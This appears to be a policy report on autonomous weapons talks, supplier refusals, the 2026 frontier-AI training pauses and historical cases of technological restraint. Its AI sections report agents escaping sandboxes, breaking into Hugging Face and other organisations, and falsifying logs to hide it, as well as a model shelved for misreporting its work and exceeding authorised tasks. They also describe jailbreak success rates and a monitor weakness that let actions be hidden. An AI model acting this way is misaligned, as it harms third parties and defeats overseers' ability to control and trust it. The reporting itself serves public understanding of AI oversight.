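| Drone with last-stage guidance, used in Ukraine | The target, on a screen | Follows the target and hits it, even if the radio link fails |
| Phalanx, a gun that has defended American warships since 1980 | When to switch on its automatic mode | Detects incoming missiles and shoots at them |
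| Harpy, an Israeli drone developed around 1990 | The area to patrol | Searches for enemy radars and dives into one |

Campaigners worry much less about Phalanx and Harpy than about weapons that hunt people, because a sensor is unlikely to mistake a civilian for a missile or a radar. But these older weapons make it hard to say whether autonomous weapons are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says they are. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that experts see no evidence yet of "fully autonomous" lethal weapons in use. Both can be right, because "fully" has no agreed meaning. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only lethal weapons that struck indiscriminately, learned in ways their users did not expect, and could not be stopped once started.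 Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have restricted China very little.

Even a single attack can be hard to classify as autonomous or human-controlled. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, and had programmed it to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the head of its manufacturer said an operator always had to approve an attack.

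Human approval can also be little more than a formality. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target in Gaza by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army replied that analysts had to check every target independently. The United States has used targeting software in Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. These programs only recommend targets, so they fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however quickly an officer accepts the recommendation.

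### Why the war in Ukraine rewards autonomy

Both armies in Ukraine rely on small drones that pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's camera-guided attack drones never reached their targets.

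Jamming causes many of these failures. The pilot's signal weakens with distance, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings can block the signal where enemy jammers are strongest. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then looks for the marked shape in each camera frame and steers towards it, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. Developers claim large improvements in accuracy, but these are hard to check.

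A drone of this kind still attacks only what its pilot chose. A more autonomous drone stores images of enemy vehicles and searches an area for anything that matches. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured Russian V2U drones and reported in June 2025 that they could do this with a commercial Nvidia computer. An enemy's examination of the hardware is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, but it does not show how often Russia used the drones this way or how well they worked. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

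Jamming does not make full autonomy inevitable, because pilots can control drones through an optical fibre instead of by radio. Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that unwind a thin fibre behind them, often for 10 or 20 kilometres. Radio jammers cannot interrupt this link, and the pilot keeps control until impact. But the fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot.

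Drone pilots are in short supply. They need weeks of training, and the enemy hunts them because they are harder to replace than their drones. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year. If an army has 1,000 pilots who can each fly ten missions a day, it can launch at most 10,000 drones a day, no matter how many its factories make. If software lets each pilot direct five drones at once, the limit rises to 50,000, but the pilot has a fifth of the time to judge each target. An army could give up most human control over its attacks this way without ever deciding to.

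Commanders have reasons to slow down. Russia and Ukraine use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that identifies targets by shape may attack its own side. According to IBTimes UK, Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, warned that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". An army may accept that risk more readily along a front line that civilians have left than in a city.

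### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that governments should check whether a new weapon is lawful. The principles are not binding and do not ban any particular weapon, which is probably why countries with positions as different as Russia's and Austria's could accept them. At the next review conference, in 2021, the members could not agree to negotiate new law, and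 UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, accused the convention of letting a few states hold the majority "hostage".

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The convention's members met a month later. Russia objected to the participation of observers, so the members held the whole meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. They asked the experts only to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Stop Killer Robots complains in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that they also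 gave the experts just ten days a year and required them to work by consensus.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. The first three counts below come from the General Assembly's records for 2023, 2024 and 2025, each titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The last comes from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

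| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 29 October 2026 (in committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Vote totals hardly changed after 2024, but the resolutions' wording became stronger. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called the 2025 resolution "modest" because it only encouraged further exchanges. In October 2026, about as many countries as before voted to urge negotiations.

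The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2026. It wants non-binding guidelines and proposed spending five years writing them. In 2025 it also turned against a separate resolution on military AI, saying the resolution could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

According to Церковный, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. China says it will support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe, but has not said when that might be. It abstained in 2024 and 2026. A French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls this calculated ambiguity. Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reports that India voted against that resolution. India abstained on the next one. It has argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that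 the subject belongs in Geneva, where India has a veto.

The number of countries willing to negotiate from the experts' draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Most do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Many follow the Red Cross's proposal, which would prohibit those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

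Reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted. IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3 groups them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as countries that develop autonomous weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement.

The 2026 review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other country backed the demand, but it forced most of the week's work into closed sessions. A diplomat told AFP that by Friday night only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations (*UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, HeadTopics). Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said "nobody's innocent" and suspected that other governments were hiding behind Russia.

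Countries at the UN talks agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus over the next two years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether to make the instrument binding. Guterres therefore missed his 2026 target, and because the process requires consensus, Russia and the United States can still block a treaty in 2028.

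### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before armies use it. In a 1995 statement that Sandberg quotes, the Red Cross said this had not happened since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. That year, a Chinese state company was offering for export a laser designed to damage eyesight, and the United States had been developing lasers that targeted enemy optics but could also blind people.

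The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers inflict one easily described injury that horrifies people, and an army that gives them up has many other ways to disable a soldier. The protocol banning them let armies keep more useful lasers, such as range-finders and those that guide bombs, and does not cover accidental blinding. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature of many different weapons, some already in use, and it can give armies speed and numbers that human pilots cannot match.

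Her argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against the narrower one the Red Cross proposes. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow Phalanx and Harpy, and it would rest on a moral objection similar to the one against blinding lasers. It would be harder to define than the ban on blinding lasers, though, because a drone that hunts for trucks will usually kill the people inside them.

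An agreement on autonomous weapons would also be much harder to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how Cold War inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. No such measurement exists for AI. Two identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a pilot's approval, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left.

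When consensus fails, willing countries can negotiate a treaty without the others, as they did to ban landmines. In 1996 the members of the same Geneva convention would agree only to tighten their rules on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and in December 1997 they opened for signature a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely. It gained more than 160 members, though not the United States, Russia, China or India. The members destroyed tens of millions of mines. Even the United States used hardly any after 1991, although it gave some to Ukraine in 2024.

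Then five members that border Russia left.

| Country | Notified the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said in March 2025 that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their soldiers needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Mines are a cheap way for a small army to slow an invasion, and Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. Russia had never joined the mine ban treaty and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member.

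Most members have kept the landmine ban, but most do not expect an invasion. Those that left had given up mines when they felt fairly safe, and changed their minds when they no longer did. Several have also been cautious about autonomous weapons. Poland, the three Baltic states and Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, although Antena 3 reports that Ukraine was open to a new protocol by November 2026. A treaty negotiated among willing countries could probably win well over a hundred signatures, but it would do little to limit the war in Ukraine, where neither army could safely give up autonomy while the other kept it.

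### When a supplier refuses

Armies now buy much of their AI from private companies, which can refuse to sell it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

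Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, held out under much greater pressure in 2026. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement the day before the deadline that the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

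President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that they went much beyond existing law. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

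Anthropic showed that a supplier can refuse, and that refusing can be expensive. But it could withhold only its own product, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same night. If the leading companies had all refused, the military would have faced a much longer delay, but each could expect a competitor to take the contract if it refused.

The refusal was also a delay rather than a permanent renunciation. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to control autonomous weapons and offered to help the Pentagon improve it, but he did not reject such weapons in principle. The drones in Ukraine also do not depend on a model like Claude. They can recognise a vehicle with small image-recognition programs running on cheap commercial computers. Many companies can supply this technology, and many armies could build it themselves.

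## Frontier AI: what developers and governments have held back

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have delayed their new models or stopped training them, most often in the second half of 2026. Anthropic also refused one customer two uses of a model it was already selling. News reports call nearly all of these episodes pauses, but the word covers four different acts.

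A company that stops training does not gain the new capability. If it trains the model but withholds release, it has the capability, and its own staff may keep using the model. It can also release the model only to customers it trusts, or disable a capability, usually by training the model to refuse certain requests and by filtering both requests and answers.

Each act guards against a different danger. Withholding a release keeps a model away from criminals but does not prevent harm the model causes while its developer is still testing it. In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to the company's Slack channels. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions had asked.

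### GPT-2 and the open letter of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

No other developer had agreed to wait. In August two computer science graduates released their own version of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and in September Salesforce published a slightly larger model. These releases may have hastened OpenAI's decision to publish the full model, but it had planned from the start to release GPT-2 in stages, and by November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI held back the full model for about nine months, until after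 both the fear of misuse and its own lead had faded.

Starting in 2020, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access over the internet, so it could cut off a customer or add a filter at any time. Most leading companies now do the same with their best models. A company that instead lets anyone download a model's parameters cannot take them back.

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. This was the first prominent call for all developers to stop together. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher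 Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No laboratory adopted the pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, so anyone who could see only the releases might have concluded that the laboratories had paused.

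### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

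This is the competition argument again, from a company that had once promised the opposite. The argument is sound if competitors would carry on anyway, but a public pledge can also influence what they do. OpenAI and Google adopted safety frameworks in the months after Anthropic did. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If several companies write such exceptions, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their rules.

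### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety guardrails switched off. The models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. They escaped from their sandbox through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies then halted some of their work.

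| Episode | What the company held back | For how long | What rivals released around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), an experimental DeepSeek model (21 August) |
| Anthropic, August | Some riskier training environments | Several weeks | The same models |
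| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days, to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access (30 September) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Shelved on 28 September | Gemini 4 Argon |

The dates show that the rest of the industry carried on after OpenAI stopped, but not that any rival rushed out a model because of it. Companies prepare releases for months, so these were probably already on their way.

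OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited form of this access fairly quickly. The two-week pause came next and applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that this was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

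OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its own account of the first days, when it shut down the kind of work that had led to the attack. But the wider programme did more than repair a single weakness. OpenAI began monitoring the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. If its staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

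The company restarted the large run on 28 August. When it published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training too. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that the pause affected its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. The pause did not visibly slow its product releases, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

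OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training used a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reach another company's chatbot. This time OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found flaws in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which it said was "11 days" after stopping (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

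Both of OpenAI's pauses therefore ended once the company was satisfied with its own repairs. But OpenAI says it will still train its most advanced models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, and it has set no date for that.

Outsiders had little part in deciding when training was safe to resume. Two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not checked the fixes by late October.

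### Astra's hacking skills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. It delayed parts of the model's development and told the White House about the delay.

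By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In one test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI still began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September because it had decided that its safeguards reduced the danger enough.

Most customers received a version of OpenAI's Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also obstruct some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI accepted this partly because it expects to loosen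 the controls as it learns which requests are harmless.

Training a model to refuse forbidden requests does not remove its ability to carry them out. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest, about one in twelve for Astra, got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch them. The company also gave both models very hard hacking tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, in simulated conditions, just before launch.

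The case is typical of restraint in this industry. Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the start of the release, and OpenAI gave up neither the model nor its most dangerous ability. But it accepted a delay and withheld that ability from most customers, though some would have paid for it.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

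The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI had finished or nearly finished the model and had announced a market for it, but withheld it because of its own test results, before any customer was harmed. The decision is therefore stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, which followed an attack on another company.

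But some of the reasons for holding back were commercial. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a company paying for it to write software would soon notice. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers who missed out on the improvement still had a very capable model. The company shelved one particular version and can still train the same abilities into a better-behaved successor.

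### Calls to slow down together

Employees of AI developers called for coordination in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

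According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

Altman and Amodei had thus both committed to the one step a company can take by itself. Coordinating the pace is much harder. The companies would have to agree on what to slow, such as the size of training runs or the date of releases, and each would need a way to check on the others. American competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so they might need the government's permission.

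Zuckerberg's answer has some support, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed something on their own. But his answer fails if one company judges the danger to be smaller than the others do, or accepts more of it to catch up. The careful companies' delays then let the careless one get ahead, as Anthropic had argued in February.

President Trump refused to slow the industry down. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls superintelligence, or SI. He also said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

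The Trump administration's main domestic measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of these measures limits what a company may train or release, but an auditor could make a company's promises more believable, which would help any later agreement.

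Some members of Congress want more restrictions. A page from Representative Lieu's office describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, saying it could not wait until 2027.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A common objection to any American limit is that China would go ahead. The two governments discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese text calls the subject AI. In both, the governments promise to exchange "views on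 risks and benefits", meet again in or by November, and have a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the governments set the second for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he described the warning channel as something they were still establishing.

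Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A likely case would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Without a warning, the victim might mistake an accident for an attack.

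The channel could also help to build trust. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, and each could detect the tests that the treaty banned. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a freeze.

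China's public response was friendly and non-committal. Asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted to continue the dialogue and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. The understanding does not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said American laboratories still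 had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By late November, the governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit the training or release of any model.

### Why the companies stopped alone and briefly

The companies have a lot of money at stake. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this pays for data centres, which earn nothing without demand for the models they run.

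But a short pause does little to reduce this revenue, because it comes from models that customers already use. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about two hours of revenue at $70 billion a year. The new monitoring is a larger, lasting expense that adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

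A long pause would do a company more commercial harm than a short one. In September alone, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. A company that stopped for two weeks might fall one release behind its rivals, while one that stopped for six months could expect to fall several behind and lose customers who can easily switch. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept the kind of delay that the 2023 letter asked for.

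The companies also had selfish reasons to stop when they did. Agents that escape during training can damage the company's own systems and expose it to lawsuits, and by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Self-interest can also explain Anthropic's two decisions. In February it refused to promise that it would stop while its rivals went on, but in August it stopped some training when its own systems were the problem, because competition gave it no reason to keep running environments that it could not control.

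This kind of restraint depends on the company being able to see the danger and expecting to fix it. Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek. OpenAI paused some work in both August and September, but each time it had a list of repairs to make and could resume once it had made them. If a company found a problem it did not know how to fix, such as a model whose aims stayed hidden from every test, a pause could last indefinitely while its rivals carried on. No developer is known to have faced that choice yet.

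The companies also could not easily have relied on one another to stop. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause only after it had ended. It announced the September pause while it was under way, but did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have depended on OpenAI to say when training had resumed.

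## What separates restraint from deployment

Secrecy ruined some earlier attempts at restraint, and it would have made a joint pause in AI training hard to check. But other technologies stayed unused even though a violation would have been easy to hide. The table compares twelve cases on conditions that might explain the difference. Its entries are rough judgements made with hindsight.

| Technology | Who could build it | Gain to a sole user | Substitute | Visibility of a violation | Harm to the user | Outcome |
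|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A few states | Very large | None | Low | Little | Built and used |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | Two states at first | Disputed | Large fission bombs | High once tested | Mainly through retaliation | Built, never used in war |
| Nuclear weapons in more countries | Perhaps 20 or more states | Large if threatened | An ally's protection | Moderate | Sanctions, lost allies | Nine states have them |
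| Nuclear tests above ground | The nuclear states | Moderate | Underground tests | High | Fallout | Ended in 1980 |
| Poison gas | Most industrial states | Large only against unprotected troops | Explosives | High in use, low in storage | Shifting wind, retaliation | Used, then mostly given up |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Small for nuclear powers | Other weapons | Low | Possible infection | Built in secret, rarely used |
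| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Large | Few | Low until publication | Possible infection | Short pause, then wide use |
| Heritable embryo editing | Thousands of people | Small so far | Embryo testing | Low until announced | Falls on the child | Three known births |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Small | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Unknown | Potentially extreme | Not built |
| Solar geoengineering | About ten states | Small or uncertain | Emission cuts, in part | High | Shared worldwide | Not deployed at scale |
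| Blinding lasers | Several states | Small | Other weapons | High in use | Retaliation | Banned before use |
| Autonomous weapons | Many states and companies | Large in wartime | Piloted drones, in part | Low | Attacks on own troops | Spreading |

Whether a technology was held back correlates best with how much an actor expected to gain from being the only one to use it. When that gain was large and nothing else would do the same job, as with the first atomic bombs and recombinant DNA, people went ahead or paused only briefly. When it was small, or another method gave much the same result, restraint has usually lasted. The number of capable actors matters less than the formula for independent decisions implies. Only two countries were close to a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and both built one. Thousands of people could edit an embryo, but only He Jiankui is known to have started pregnancies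 with edited ones.

The hydrogen bomb does not fit this pattern well. Restraint should have been fairly easy because the bomb had a good substitute and its tests were easy to detect, but Truman went ahead because he feared that the Soviet Union would get it first. Leaders' beliefs about what they would gain from a technology can therefore matter more than their technical advisers' estimates.

Biological weapons offered little to a nuclear power, but the Soviet Union still built an enormous programme, partly because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating. Many countries without nuclear weapons had the industry to build them, and some had dangerous neighbours. An ally's protection helps to explain why South Korea stopped, but Sweden also stopped without such a guarantee.

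Recombinant DNA experiments promised large gains and were hard to detect, yet no laboratory is known to have broken the pause, probably because a laboratory that cheated would have had to publish its results to benefit. A government can benefit from a secret weapon without telling anyone how it was made, so its rivals usually need spies or inspectors to find out about it.

### Why arms control is rare

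Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that arm against each other often end up no safer, so both could save money by agreeing not to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom make such agreements. They consider fear of cheating an incomplete explanation, because a country could let foreign inspectors go anywhere at any time, and its rival would then not have to trust it.

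Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. Someone checking a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base and what other weapons it holds. An inspected country must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival would do better by using the information against it.

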